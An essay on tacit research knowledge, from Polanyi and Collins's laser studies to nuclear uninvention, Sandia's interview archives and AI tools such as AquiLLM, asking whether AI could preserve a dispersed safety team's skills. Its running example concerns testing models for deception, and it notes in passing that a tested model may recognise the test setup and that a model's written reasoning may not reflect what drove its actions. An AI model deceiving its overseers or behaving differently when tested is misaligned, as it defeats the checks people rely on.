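# Whether AI systems could store and transmit tacit research knowledge

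## What tacit research knowledge is and how communities lose it

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not put into words, and perhaps could not. Explicit knowledge is what they have recorded in words, symbols, diagrams or code, which anyone can copy without meeting the author. A paper reports a method and a result, but the person who did the work also knows which steps need particular care, which readings to distrust, and when an experiment that seems to have failed is worth another week. Newcomers mostly learn this by working beside someone who already knows it. So when a research community disperses, meaning that its members leave the work and train no successors, much of their skill may be lost even though their papers survive.

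AI models have made it reasonable to ask whether that loss is avoidable. A model might pick up some of the skill by learning from research records (code, experiment logs, chats and meeting transcripts) or from daily use as a researcher's assistant. It could in principle pass the skill on years later to people who never met those who first had it. How plausible this is depends on what the skill consists of. Sociologists of science have been collecting evidence on that since the early 1970s, much of it from laser laboratories and nuclear weapons programmes.

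### Polanyi's claim

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré physical chemist who worked in Britain in the mid-twentieth century. He is best known for putting it as "we can know more than we can tell". The usual example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but almost nobody can explain. Parents teach it by showing the child what to do and letting them practise, rather than by giving them a list of instructions.

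Polanyi had a political reason for caring about tacit knowledge. According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, he feared for the freedom of science under Hitler and Stalin and disliked British proposals for the state to plan research. If a scientist's skill is too personal for the state to possess, then only people who have done research can understand and manage it. The concept therefore began as an argument that no central body could hold what scientists know, so it is an odd starting point for a plan to store that knowledge in a machine. Polanyi's claim may be true even though it was politically useful to him, but it needs independent evidence. An influential early piece of that evidence came from a student who had never heard of the concept.

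### The TEA laser

Harry Collins was a British sociology student when he began asking physicists how they had learned to build the TEA laser, a new gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. He wrote *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a paper on how the laser spread, before a referee told him that his subject was tacit knowledge. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran a TEA laser in 1968 and kept it secret until early 1970. The device cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

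In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members in depth, and later visited the North American laboratories where the technique originated. TEA lasers suited his study because it was easy to tell whether a laser worked. He recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that a working one could make the laboratory wall smoke.

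Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that learned the technique did so through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges with a group that already had it. Collins mapped twelve such transfers, and in four of them somebody moved for a longer stay. Contact did not guarantee success. Laboratories failed after a visit, then telephoned and visited again. One British group gave up after building a laser that looked to its members like an exact copy of a working one but did not work.

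Two details explain much of this. One is the position of the capacitor, a heavy component that stores charge. A physicist who had only the circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long. The lead's inductance was then too high for the laser to work, and nothing in the diagram indicated the problem. A physicist who had visited a successful laboratory would have seen an awkward metal frame holding the capacitor up near the electrode, and would have built one too.

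The other detail is the shape of the electrodes. A source laboratory passed on equations for the profile and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One laboratory found the machining impossible. Meanwhile, another British group had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked, so the explicit instructions, though full and precise, specified an exactness that was not needed. Collins put the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

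The experts lacked a complete account, rather than having one they found hard to put into words. One of the laser's developers told Collins that he had four mutually contradictory theories of how the device worked. A visitor could still learn the skill, because copying the whole arrangement included the parts that mattered along with those that did not.

Collins also found that every laboratory that passed the skill on had built a working laser itself. People described two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed. This is the most awkward of his findings for anyone who hopes to keep research skill in an AI model, because a model trained on the whole archive also seems to have all the particulars without having built a laser.

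The study is limited as evidence about tacit knowledge. Some of what the papers left out was secret, and could have been put into words. The early articles served mainly to claim priority, and a member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that they proved the device had been built without enabling anyone else to build it. Competing laboratories answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. (In 2021 Collins remembered the journals as containing very good information, a more favorable account than the one in his original paper.) The sample is a handful of laboratories and one device, in a field so new that nobody had learned its techniques as a student, and Collins himself thought the case was probably unusually well suited to making his point. He did not claim that written sources could never suffice, since a laboratory might always reinvent the device. By the time he published, there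 was even an article with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but the one American group he knew to be following it had started by telephoning the authors.

He thought the argument extended beyond apparatus, and his example was school algebra. A teacher can cover the rules for solving an equation in a week, but teaching students how to use the symbol *x* takes longer. They have to learn that it means the same in chalk as in ink, that it can stand for anything but must stand for the same thing throughout a problem, and that it may be a different number in the next problem. Anyone who tried to write down all such rules would end up with something like a list of every past use of *x*, which would not determine how to use *x* in a new case. If that is right, a field whose work is mostly code and mathematics has tacit knowledge too.

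### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins (2001) defined tacit knowledge as things that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. This definition covers both knowledge that cannot be written down and knowledge that nobody has written down yet but somebody still may. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins insists that the subject makes sense only when divided into three kinds: relational, somatic and collective.

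*Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could say but have not said, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or have never thought it worth mentioning. The capacitor lead is a fair laboratory example. No diagram could convey it until someone noticed that it mattered, though it can now be explained in a sentence.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge is skill held in a trained body, such as the ability to balance on a bicycle. In the early days of the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, a laboratory needed a technician with what Dennis calls "golden hands", the one person who could get the reaction to work. In physics, Western laboratories failed for about twenty years to match Russian measurements of how well a sapphire crystal rings. The Moscow team hung the crystal from a Chinese silk thread greased with pig fat, and their exact technique was too subtle to describe. A group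 in Glasgow succeeded only after its members visited Moscow and one of the Russians came to Glasgow.

*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living in that community. Examples include the rules of a language and how to ride a bicycle in traffic, as distinct from how to balance on one. Collins found a laboratory example in the early 1970s, when he moved from studying lasers to studying gravitational-wave detectors. He could not tell which detectors worked, and the physicists could not tell him because they disagreed about it themselves. Joseph Weber had claimed a detection. If another group's detector detected nothing, either Weber was wrong or the other detector was faulty, and repeating the experiment could not settle the matter while people disagreed about what counted as a proper repetition. The physicists settled it by argument, and eventually they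 broadly agreed that Weber had mishandled his statistics. Newcomers learn to make such judgments by taking part in the community.

Taber (2013), reviewing the book in which Collins set out the scheme, counts craft knowledge as collective if it travels between laboratories only when staff do, which would seem to move the capacitor lead from the first kind to the third. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* rejects the third kind altogether. It argues that Collins confuses a logical point about what understanding must presuppose with a factual claim about what a group possesses, and that a social account of how individuals interpret one another would explain the same things. The dispute matters in practice because one surviving expert might carry the knowledge across a gap if it sits in individuals who learned it socially, but would not be enough if it belongs to the group.

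This division matters more to whether research skill can be stored than how any one case is classified. Better records and better questions could in principle capture the relational kind. The somatic kind requires either human hands or a machine that replaces them. For the DNA reaction, laboratories now buy an instrument and train people to run it. The collective kind is the hardest to store, and Collins's later doubts about language models are based largely on it.

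### Uninvention

A skill that passes only from person to person should be lost if people stop passing it on. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this idea to nuclear weapons, which were widely regarded as permanent. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argued that if design work stopped and no new generation of designers learned from the old, the weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. Textbook physics would survive, but the designers' know-how would die with them. Anyone who wanted the weapons back would have to reinvent them in part, because no set of instructions would be complete enough to copy.

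The article reappears as a chapter of MacKenzie (1996), *Knowing Machines*, where the gap is long, perhaps two generations. The chapter includes an analogy with some modern archaeologists who believe they have recovered the lost art of chipping flint tools. They may be right, but no Stone Age toolmaker can examine their technique, so it is hard to know whether they have recovered the old skill or invented a new one that produces similar flakes.

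Part of the evidence is how nuclear weapons spread. Soviet designers set out to copy the first American bomb. They had no contact with the American team, but the spy Klaus Fuchs had given them measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their case, write that the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain also began by copying. Although several of its scientists had worked on the American project, the work took longer than the original had and ended in a noticeably different design.

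The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from within the United States. In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, whose cleared staff could read everything that Los Alamos, the first laboratory, had written down. Few of them had designed a weapon before, and relations between the laboratories were so bad that their staff rarely worked side by side. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, were embarrassing failures, and it did not succeed until 1955.

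Other factors confound all of these cases. The Soviet Union spent much of the four years building an entire industry in a country wrecked by war. Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so its failures may reflect ambition as much as missing skill. By MacKenzie's dates, Britain took about five years from the start of its programme to its first test, even with veterans of the American project on its staff, while the Soviet Union took four without any. Their resources and priorities differed too much for this comparison to support a firm conclusion, but personal contact was plainly not the only thing that determined the pace. The fact that fits the thesis least well comes from MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves, who report that, outside the United States, every country's first test seems to have worked. They accept that this counts against any strong version of the view that tacit knowledge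 stays where it was made.

The interviews bear more directly on research skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi spoke to nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories, keeping to unclassified matters. The designers kept coming back to judgement, a feel for what would work and how far to trust a calculation. They did not think computer simulations could replace it. A new designer with a background in the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Estimates of the number of good designers in the country in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to about seventy. Younger designers learned by working with older ones, who reviewed their results before anyone relied on them.

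One designer tried to get round the problem by writing a classified textbook of weapons design, but found that he could not. "It's too dynamic," he said. He had the knowledge, the clearance, a permitted readership and good reason to finish, so secrecy does not explain his failure, though it does explain some of the gaps in the laser papers. This is one man's report of one attempt, and a better interviewer or a recording of him at work might have captured more.

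The testimony also came from interested parties. Opponents of a ban on nuclear testing had used some of it in their campaign, and people whose jobs depend on having rare judgement have a motive to exaggerate its rarity. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise both points, and add that their interviewees had spent their careers on unusually demanding designs. The need for judgement is more open to dispute for simpler designs.

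A country whose designers had all gone would not have lost everything. MacKenzie gives three reasons for caution about how much it would lose. People who start again know that the thing is possible and roughly how hard it is, they can borrow skill from neighbouring fields that never closed, and there may be a cruder route to a result that is good enough. Dennis takes a similar view: a programme without the tacit knowledge probably will not stop, but it will fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, grants that a disarmed state could probably rebuild if it no longer cared about time, difficulty or cost. He treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of a wider loss that also includes materials, institutions and the shared belief that the work is worth doing.

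On this reading, uninvention means that recovering a lost skill takes time and involves repeating old mistakes. Whether the delay is acceptable depends on why someone wants the skill back and how soon.

Dennis points out that the machinists and the people who assembled the weapons had tacit knowledge of their own, as the designers did, and MacKenzie describes how workers in the production plants learned to fill gaps in the specifications. If each trade holds only part of the skill, getting the trades to work together is presumably a skill too, and no single specialist need have all of it.

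That would make preservation harder. Someone who recorded every specialist might still miss how they dealt with one another, for instance whom an engineer asked when two results disagreed and whose doubts were enough to stop the work. What people know also changes as they work, so if a community shrinks without fully dispersing, there may be no single moment when the skill is lost. For the same reason, a perfect copy of what a group knew in one year might be a poor guide to what it would have known ten years later.

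### Why ask this about AI safety research

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. Suppose it came to look easy because the models of the time behaved well, and funders and laboratories moved their money and staff elsewhere. If the evidence later reversed, perhaps because more capable models behaved differently, the field would have to restart, possibly in a hurry, after the people who knew how to do the work had spent years on other things. Knowledge could be lost even if all of them were still alive, because skills decay when people stop using them. Someone who last ran an experiment ten years ago may remember that there was a trick to it, but not what it was.

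The reasons for caution about weapons apply here too. The newcomers would know that certain experiments had once worked, and they could hire from the rest of machine learning, which would presumably be thriving. General engineering skill is therefore not at risk, but the craft of particular kinds of safety experiment is, and so is the judgement (often called research taste) about which question, design or running experiment deserves more effort.

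In a hypothetical example, a small team tests AI models for deception, meaning whether a model misleads the people who use or oversee it. The team disbands, and ten years later a group of newcomers takes up the same work. They have the old team's papers, code, meeting transcripts and 5,000 logged runs, along with an archived model that the team had used as a research assistant, but they have nobody from the team.

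The newcomers rerun one of the old tests on a current model, and it finds no deception. The model may be honest, the test may be out of date, or the newcomers may have set it up wrongly in a way the old team would have spotted at once. The old team probably came to distrust dozens of the 5,000 runs soon after doing them, but the log entries for those runs may look no different from the rest. Some of the knowledge the newcomers lack is relational, meaning that someone could have written it down but nobody thought to. Very little of it is somatic. Some is surely collective, such as the team's working sense of when a misleading answer is deception and when it is only a mistake.

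The old team's skill will reach the newcomers only if every one of several steps succeeds. The team's records must contain traces of the skill itself, beyond the results it produced. A model must have learned the skill from those records or from daily use, so that it is present in the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) or in material the model can look up and apply. The model and the records must still be usable after ten years of changes in hardware, software and owners. The newcomers must be able to learn the skill themselves or have the model exercise it for them. Finally, somebody must check that the result is the old team's skill and not a fluent imitation, without being able to ask anyone from the old team. Collins could tell that a laser worked by the smoke coming off the wall. A test for deception that finds nothing is harder to interpret, much like a gravitational-wave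 detector that detects nothing, and the physicists who had to interpret that result could at least debate it with one another.

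## What transcripts, code and logs record of research skill

In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers tried to put experts' skill into computers by building expert systems, programs that gave advice in a narrow field by applying hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed an expert, turned the answers into rules, ran the program on some cases and went back to the expert with its mistakes. The work was so slow and tedious that people in the field called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

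One of the quicker successes was PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes how engineers at Stanford built it using less than 50 hours of a lung specialist's time at a San Francisco medical centre. From 100 cases, chosen to cover the range of diseases, they extracted 55 rules that no textbook contained. Under one rule, a patient with some obstruction, some difficulty passing gas into the blood and unusually large lung volumes very probably has emphysema. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with the expert about 90 to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how exact a match the engineers required.

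Feigenbaum thought that much of what an expert knows stays private because the expert cannot state it: "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." That is close to Polanyi's phrase, but Feigenbaum was more hopeful. He believed that a second person could bring the knowledge out by analysing how the expert handled many specific problems. PUFF's wrong diagnoses seem to have helped bring out much of it. They sometimes surprised or frustrated the specialist, who could see the mistake and help the engineers fill the gap in the rules. The method therefore needs the expert to take part, and it needs problems that the expert can judge quickly, unlike the question of whether it was right to give a failing experiment another week.

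Companies soon tried the method on employees who were about to leave. In 1985 the Campbell Soup Company built a system with Aldo Cimino, who was retiring after 44 years. According to Oravec's *Canning Knowledge*, the company reportedly meant the program to replace him, instead of training apprentices. The Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems*, an exhibit text from the mid-1980s, includes one of the system's rules: if the temperature is wrong at a certain cooling spray, the air signals to and from its controller are correct and its valve is not open, then the valve is faulty. The rule would help a maintenance worker only with a fault that somebody had already met and described.

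Southern California Edison, an electricity company, did something similar with Tom Kelly, the engineer who had been solely responsible for monitoring its 33 major dams for twenty years. The program, which began with a single dam, warned when instrument readings were out of range and suggested diagnoses for seepage. *The Kelly System* (Grime and colleagues, 1988), which Kelly co-wrote, claims only that the program captured "some of" his expertise.

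*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) used a telephone survey to trace commercial expert systems from a 1987 catalogue and found that most had fallen out of use by 1992, while about a third were thriving. The abandoned systems mostly failed because users did not accept them, priorities changed, or companies could not keep the developers or manage the move from development to maintenance. Technical and economic problems were less often the cause. Programs meant to outlast an expert therefore still depended on the people who used, developed and maintained them.

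### Sandia's recorded interviews

A larger attempt kept the interviews themselves instead of extracting rules from them. By the early 1990s Sandia National Laboratories, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, had no new weapons to design, and the engineers who had designed the existing ones were retiring. Sandia began its Knowledge Preservation Project in 1994. Sandia's press release *Innovative Data Retrieval Technology Helps Labs Preserve Weapons Technology Knowledge* describes the aim as capturing what these engineers had shared with colleagues but never written down.

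Staff recorded more than 1,500 hours of video and put it on the laboratory's classified network. They also transcribed many of the interviews by hand to make the text searchable. McMahon, Appel and Whitley report in *Knowledge Preservation for Repository Systems* that finding anything useful was still so tedious that people seldom tried. The recordings were "available but unused" for over a decade.

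In 2012 Sandia started again with the same tapes. Retirees watched them, picked out clips of five to ten minutes and labelled each clip with keywords, and Sandia put the clips on an internal site modelled on YouTube. Weapons engineers now use them to find out why their predecessors made particular design decisions. A later Sandia archive, for research on the nuclear fuel cycle, links recorded talks and interviews to transcripts, slides and the documents the speakers mention. Sandia Lab News reports that this archive gets about 2,000 visits a month from a staff of 180, or roughly eleven visits each. Staff apparently do open the archive, but their visits are weak evidence that anyone learned a skill from it.

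McMahon and colleagues found that in almost all of the weapons interviews, the retirees cared less about technical details than about approaches that had worked, traps they had fallen into and tricks they wished they had learned earlier. These lessons are relational tacit knowledge, and an interviewer can evidently still collect some of them at the end of a career.

The tapes became usable, however, because people who already had the skill chose the five minutes worth watching. Once a community has dispersed, nobody is left to do that. A language model could now transcribe and index 1,500 hours cheaply, but choosing the useful clips takes some of the judgement that the tapes were supposed to preserve. In addition to the recordings, Sandia's active and retired engineers teach about 80 courses, and a small group of early-career staff spend eleven months in a programme that includes individual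 meetings with senior designers.

### What each kind of record keeps

An interview depends on what people remember and think worth mentioning. Researchers also leave records as they work, and the hypothetical team that tested models for deception would have left several kinds.

A research team's papers would show the final design of each test and the argument for the result. They would mostly leave out why the team preferred that design to the four it tried first, which would get at most a line in an appendix. As a rough guide to the scale of such omissions, McMahon and colleagues estimate, in a neighbouring field, that the documents submitted to a nuclear regulator are likely to contain less than 1% of the recorded information behind them. When the American government abandoned its planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in 2010, the Department of Energy had about two million documents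 and other items from the project to keep. It had so many because of strict record-keeping rules and a licensing process that required shared access to possible evidence. Few research groups have a regulator that requires this of them.

Code comes with a history if the team uses version control, software that stores each saved change with its date, its author and a short message. A newcomer might see, for example, that somebody raised the threshold for calling an answer deceptive from 0.5 to 0.7 in the week before a deadline, with the message "fix threshold". That message wouldn't show whether the change corrected a real error or rescued a result that the team later stopped believing. Abandoned attempts survive only if somebody saved them to the shared history, and programmers often tidy their changes before sharing them.

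Experiment logs are better at keeping failures, because the software records every run. An entry typically includes the settings, measurements and times, but rarely the reason for starting or stopping the run. A run that ends after three hours may have crashed or used up its budget, or a researcher may have looked at the curve and decided that it was hopeless. That decision is an exercise of research judgement, but in the log it can look exactly like a crash. A one-sentence note typed at the time would have distinguished the three cases. Logs this sparse also give a model less information for forecasting a new experiment.

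Reasons are more common in chat and meeting transcripts, where people argue about whether to believe a result and talk one another out of bad ideas. A transcript may be the only record of an idea that the group rejected before anyone tried it. Transcripts can also preserve some of the working relationships between specialists. But people leave out whatever everyone present already knows. "It's the same problem as in March" is enough explanation for the people in the meeting, but other readers won't know which problem it refers to. The transcript also doesn't include the plot the group was looking at.

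Video of bench work records details that nobody thought to mention. Footage from one of the successful laser laboratories would have shown the capacitor's awkward frame, and a viewer could have copied it without knowing that it mattered. Video would be less useful for learning how the Russian physicists greased their silk thread, since it is hard to see how much grease to use and how it should feel. Video also leaves out reasons unless the person talks while working. It includes failed attempts if the camera runs all day, but not if somebody only films a demonstration once the technique works.

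For researchers who work mostly in code, the nearest equivalent to recording work at a lab bench is recording the screen. A screen recording would show which plots a person looked at before stopping a run, how long they looked and which ones they skipped. The other records contain almost none of this, and it might be some of the best evidence of what an experienced researcher pays attention to. But it is uncomfortable to ask people to have their screens recorded continuously, and they may work differently if they know they are being watched.

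### AquiLLM

A group that kept all of this would soon have trouble finding the right five minutes, as Sandia did. Stark, Saikrishnan and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source system for research groups with this problem in *AquiLLM*. They developed it while working with an astrophysics group at the University of California, Los Angeles. A group can run the system without a commercial AI service, so unpublished work need not go to a company.

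Members put papers, notes, images and recordings into shared collections, and the system transcribes the audio and video. When somebody asks a question, the system retrieves passages similar to the question in meaning or wording, ranks them and gives the best ones to a language model, which writes an answer with links to its sources.

The system also has a memory and "skills" files. A skills file is a page of instructions, such as a plotting standard or a data-processing checklist, which the system adds to the prompt whenever somebody opens a chat about that collection. When a newcomer asks a question, the group's conventions are therefore already in the prompt. But a member of the group has to write the file, so it contains only what that person could put into words.

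AquiLLM's memory comes closer to picking up skill through use. It stores facts about each user, such as their goals and projects, and retrieves relevant parts of their earlier conversations. But it is off by default, partly because stale memories can mislead and partly for privacy. Stark and colleagues treat it as private data and keep it out of the shared collections. If the deception team had used this version of AquiLLM, newcomers would inherit the documents and the skills files, but not automatically what the system had gathered from years of conversation with the team.

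In an earlier test of retrieval, Boscoe, Saikrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *AquiLLM*, asked five astronomers from one research group to judge the system's answers. The group assembled 31 documents, including 15 journal articles, and agreed on reference answers to ten questions. Each astronomer asked the system each question up to three times, without internet access, and rated the answers from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the sources. The 141 answers had an average rating of 3.8, with about 69% rated 4 or 5 and about 18% rated 1 or 2.

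The average hides a large difference between kinds of question. Four questions that asked for a fact averaged 4.17. Three that asked for a comparison between models, datasets or results averaged 2.97, and one astronomer commented that "when asked to reason across papers it fell apart". (The highest average of all, 4.73, went to a question that asked for scientific interpretation, but there was only one such question.)

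Many of the errors were plausible. In a comparison of two models that estimate galaxies' distances, the system reported that one had 2.4 times the bias of the other, but the source supported a figure of 1.2. When asked how a brightness measurement is computed, it said it could not find the method, then explained one that the documents did not support. It also sometimes reported that information was missing when the collection contained it, or answered about one astronomical survey without checking which one the user meant.

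The astronomers caught these errors because they knew the material, some of which they had written. The deception team's successors would lack that knowledge. A better model might make fewer mistakes, since this one had to fit in the limited processor memory of the research cloud that hosted the system, but Boscoe and colleagues trace several of the failures to the retrieval and the surrounding software. The ratings are also rough, because each astronomer scored different answers on a scale with no written definitions, so a low score could reflect either a bad answer or a harsh rater.

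More basically, the test hardly touched tacit knowledge. Boscoe and colleagues describe meeting notes, emails and unpublished manuscripts as tacit knowledge, but such documents can contain at most traces of it. They left out most such material and used published papers, technical documents and some unpublished work to establish a baseline. Stark and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the system on meeting minutes, Slack messages or code comments. There is reasonable evidence that AquiLLM can find a stated fact in a small collection, but none yet that it can recover a group's tacit skills from its informal records.

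### Questioning the people who remain

AquiLLM works with whatever people have put into it. An alternative is to have an AI agent, a model that acts in steps, question people across the organisation before they leave. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) built such an agent in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*. It starts by asking a junior employee about a subject. It then updates its draft description, criticises it and decides whether to ask another question or move to somebody else. If an employee mentions a colleague who may know more, the agent puts that colleague at the top of its list of people to question.

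The idea suits a community whose knowledge is spread across many people. The agent achieved what Zuin and colleagues call full-knowledge recall in 820 of 864 trials (94.9%), often without speaking to the one person who had known everything at the start.

However, the trials were simulations in which GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, played the agent and all the employees of invented companies with 20 to 200 people. The knowledge was a description of a database table with 5 or 20 columns, and one employee began with all of it. The simulation used an epidemic model to spread the facts about each column to colleagues, with the spread weakening over time. The agent then had to reconstruct the description. It reached the original expert 48% of the time in the 20-person companies, but only 14% of the time in the 200-person companies. Reaching the expert had almost no correlation with how faithful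 the agent's final description was (-0.06).

Full recall also means less than it sounds, because a trial counted if the final description at least mentioned every column, and the agent knew the column names before it asked any questions. Results on the other, more informative measures were mixed. An AI judge comparing the descriptions with the originals gave them an average of 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness but only 2.65 for coherence.

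The simulation does support the narrow claim that an agent can reassemble scattered facts if the people who hold them can state them. Each simulated employee had a written list of what it knew, so none had any somatic or collective tacit knowledge, or anything like the capacitor frame, which a real engineer might never think to mention. Zuin and colleagues are now trying the agent with real employees at their company, Kunumi, and report only that early results suggest better documentation. The agent also has to reach people before they leave or forget what they know.

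### When agents do the work

The records are much fuller when the researcher is an AI agent that writes code, runs it and reads the results. Its software can log every command, edited file and error message, and whatever text the model wrote before each step. Abandoned attempts are saved by default, since nobody has to decide whether they are worth keeping. This makes the records large. Zuin and colleagues' simulations alone produced more than 300,000 interactions and 45 million words.

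But such a log records how the agent works, not how an experienced researcher does. Suppose the deception team asked an agent to find out why a test had stopped working. It might run thirty variants overnight, because runs take little effort and it does not get bored. An experienced member of the team might instead have read ten of the test conversations and noticed that the model being tested recognised the setup. A model trained on the agent's log would learn to run thirty variants but not to read the conversations, either because nobody needed to read them or because somebody read them on their own screen, which the log does not record.

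The human skill left in the log is in the instructions people give, the plans they reject and when they interrupt. If a researcher stops the agent after the fourth variant and types "this is measuring politeness, drop it", a newcomer may learn more from that line than from the rest of the night's output. Researchers in a hurry will often close the session without typing anything, and then the log records the decision without the reason, as an ordinary experiment log would.

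Agent logs appear to supply another kind of reason, since many models write out their reasoning before they act. But that text is also model output and may not describe what actually produced the action. When astronomers repeated a question in the AquiLLM test, the system sometimes searched the documents and sometimes answered with no visible search, even if it had searched successfully before. The system's explanation of any one answer would not have shown how easily it could have done the other. Zuin and colleagues' agent had a related weakness in judging its own work. Its average rating of its descriptions fell from 7.4 out of 10 to 6.7 when it could see the originals, although the two sets of scores ranked the descriptions in a broadly similar order.

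If an agent still runs, newcomers can test its stated reason for a decision by rerunning the decision with the conditions changed, which they could not do with a retired colleague. For example, if the agent wrote that it dropped a variant because the sample was too small, they can give it the same situation several times with a larger sample and see whether it still drops the variant.

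## The argument that expert knowledge lives in conversation models never see

Even a group that saved every file would lose most of what its members said to one another over lunch. Harry Collins, who found that physicists learned to build lasers by visiting and telephoning one another, thinks that research judgement forms in this kind of talk. He and the computer scientist Simon Thorne have built an argument about language models on that view. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, do not number their premises, but their reasoning amounts to this:

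1. Experts decide what to take seriously mostly by tacit knowledge, which they acquire by talking with one another in small, closed groups.
2. New scientific knowledge circulates in this talk before anyone writes much of it down.
3. Language models learn from what people have written, and nobody invites them into the conversations.
4. So models are least reliable where experts are still working out what to believe.

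Collins and Thorne expect models to do well on settled questions, because by then the literature reflects what the experts concluded. If models suddenly get better at some kind of question, Collins and Thorne suspect that people have written more about it or that developers have corrected the answers by hand. They accept that better training and larger models also help, but don't think such improvements show that a model has learned to reason.

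If this argument is right, the hypothetical team that tested models for deception could pass on its settled results to a model through its papers, but not the judgement its successors most need, which it was still forming when it disbanded.

### The paper that physicists ignored

The evidence about how experts decide comes from a 2014 study by Collins. He sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university physics professor and asked whether they would follow it up. The paper attacked the standard kind of detector, in which laser light travels through a vacuum. One physicist called it "professionally done", with clear figures and mostly explained equations. But the physicists recognised it as fringe science and did not study it further.

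Collins listed eight reasons, drawing on their answers and his own knowledge of the field. He contributed one, that physicists' training directs their attention to some questions and journals and away from others. The physicists gave the other seven. The paper's style was subtly wrong. They had never heard of the journal, never heard of the author, and never come across this article or a similar one by him. The author had little record of scientific accomplishment. The journal and the paper drew on the same small circle of authors and citations. The paper was also a typical attack on relativity, and physicists had stopped taking such attacks seriously.

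Collins and Thorne regard almost all of these judgements as tacit, but a program could check several of them from written sources, such as the author's record and the pattern of citations. They admit that somebody could build an index of self-citation, though they doubt that anyone would know where to set the limit. *Automating the Horae* (2016), a study of automated screening at the main preprint server for physics, describes a neural network that picks out bad papers quite quickly. At least some of the physicists' sorting therefore seems possible from text.

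They answer that a statistical filter would also throw out every radical new idea. Physicists reject most such ideas but give some a hearing, especially if the person proposing them has earned respect. One physicist Collins asked mentioned the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein". Joseph Weber got a hearing when he claimed that resonant bars, the kind of detector he had used, were orders of magnitude more sensitive than other physicists believed. To decide which strange claims deserve a week's attention, someone needs to know who has earned that respect, and a publication list doesn't show all of it.

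The study covers a few physicists and one paper, which Collins expected them to reject. He and Thorne do not report asking a model to judge the same paper. The study is decent evidence about how experts choose what to read, but it can't show that a model would choose differently.

### Monty Hall after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne tested models on variants of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about a game show. A contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the other two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to show a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. The contestant should switch, because the first box has a one-in-three chance of containing the car and the other unopened box has a two-in-three chance.

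In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. ChatGPT still advised switching, even though the contestant could see the car. About a year later it answered correctly. Collins and Thorne presume that people had discussed the glass doors online, or that developers had put in the right answer by hand.

They then wrote a version that nobody had discussed, in which the few survivors of an apocalypse play the game in the usual way, and asked whether the contestant should switch. All 20 models on their panel advised switching. Some mentioned the apocalypse, but none mentioned that a survivor might prefer a goat to a car.

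For comparison, Collins and Thorne explained the original puzzle and its solution to a group of people and asked them the same question. They received 14 replies and discarded four, two because they gave no explanation and two because they disputed the standard solution. All ten remaining people raised the possibility that a goat would be worth more, although some got the odds wrong. Even if all four discarded replies counted as failures, ten out of 14 is far better than none out of 20. The people may have guessed that the researchers had mentioned the apocalypse for a reason, but that guess is arguably part of the social understanding the researchers were testing for.

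Collins and Thorne published their paper in the philosophy journal Synthese in April 2026, but they ran this test around the last week of April 2025. The models they tested included GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, so the result is poor evidence about current models. Collins and Thorne expected models to handle the puzzle differently within a year or two, once people had read about it. This makes their explanation hard to test, because they could attribute a correct answer today to their own paper. A fair test would need new, unpublished puzzles.

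It is also unclear that the models failed because they had missed any conversation. Knowing what a goat is worth after an apocalypse doesn't require access to closed meetings of experts, and people have written plenty about surviving disasters. The models failed to connect two things that were both in print. In another test, Collins told ChatGPT that the doors were opaque but that the goats had defecated on their way into the boxes, and it handled this version perfectly. He and Thorne say that how it did so "remains a puzzle". Their theory has particular trouble explaining this result, since it seems unlikely that anyone had written about that version.

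They call their second explanation overshadowing. Sometimes people have written so much about a standard problem that a model gives the standard answer even when a small change to the problem makes that answer absurd. One of their examples comes from Nikhil Anand, who asked GPT-4o about a dead cat in a box with a radioactive isotope, whereas the famous thought experiment begins with a live cat. GPT-4o put the probability that the cat was alive a day later at 50%. When Anand asked how a farmer could cross a river with one goat, the model's answer had the farmer rowing back and forth, as in the traditional puzzle that also includes a wolf and a cabbage.

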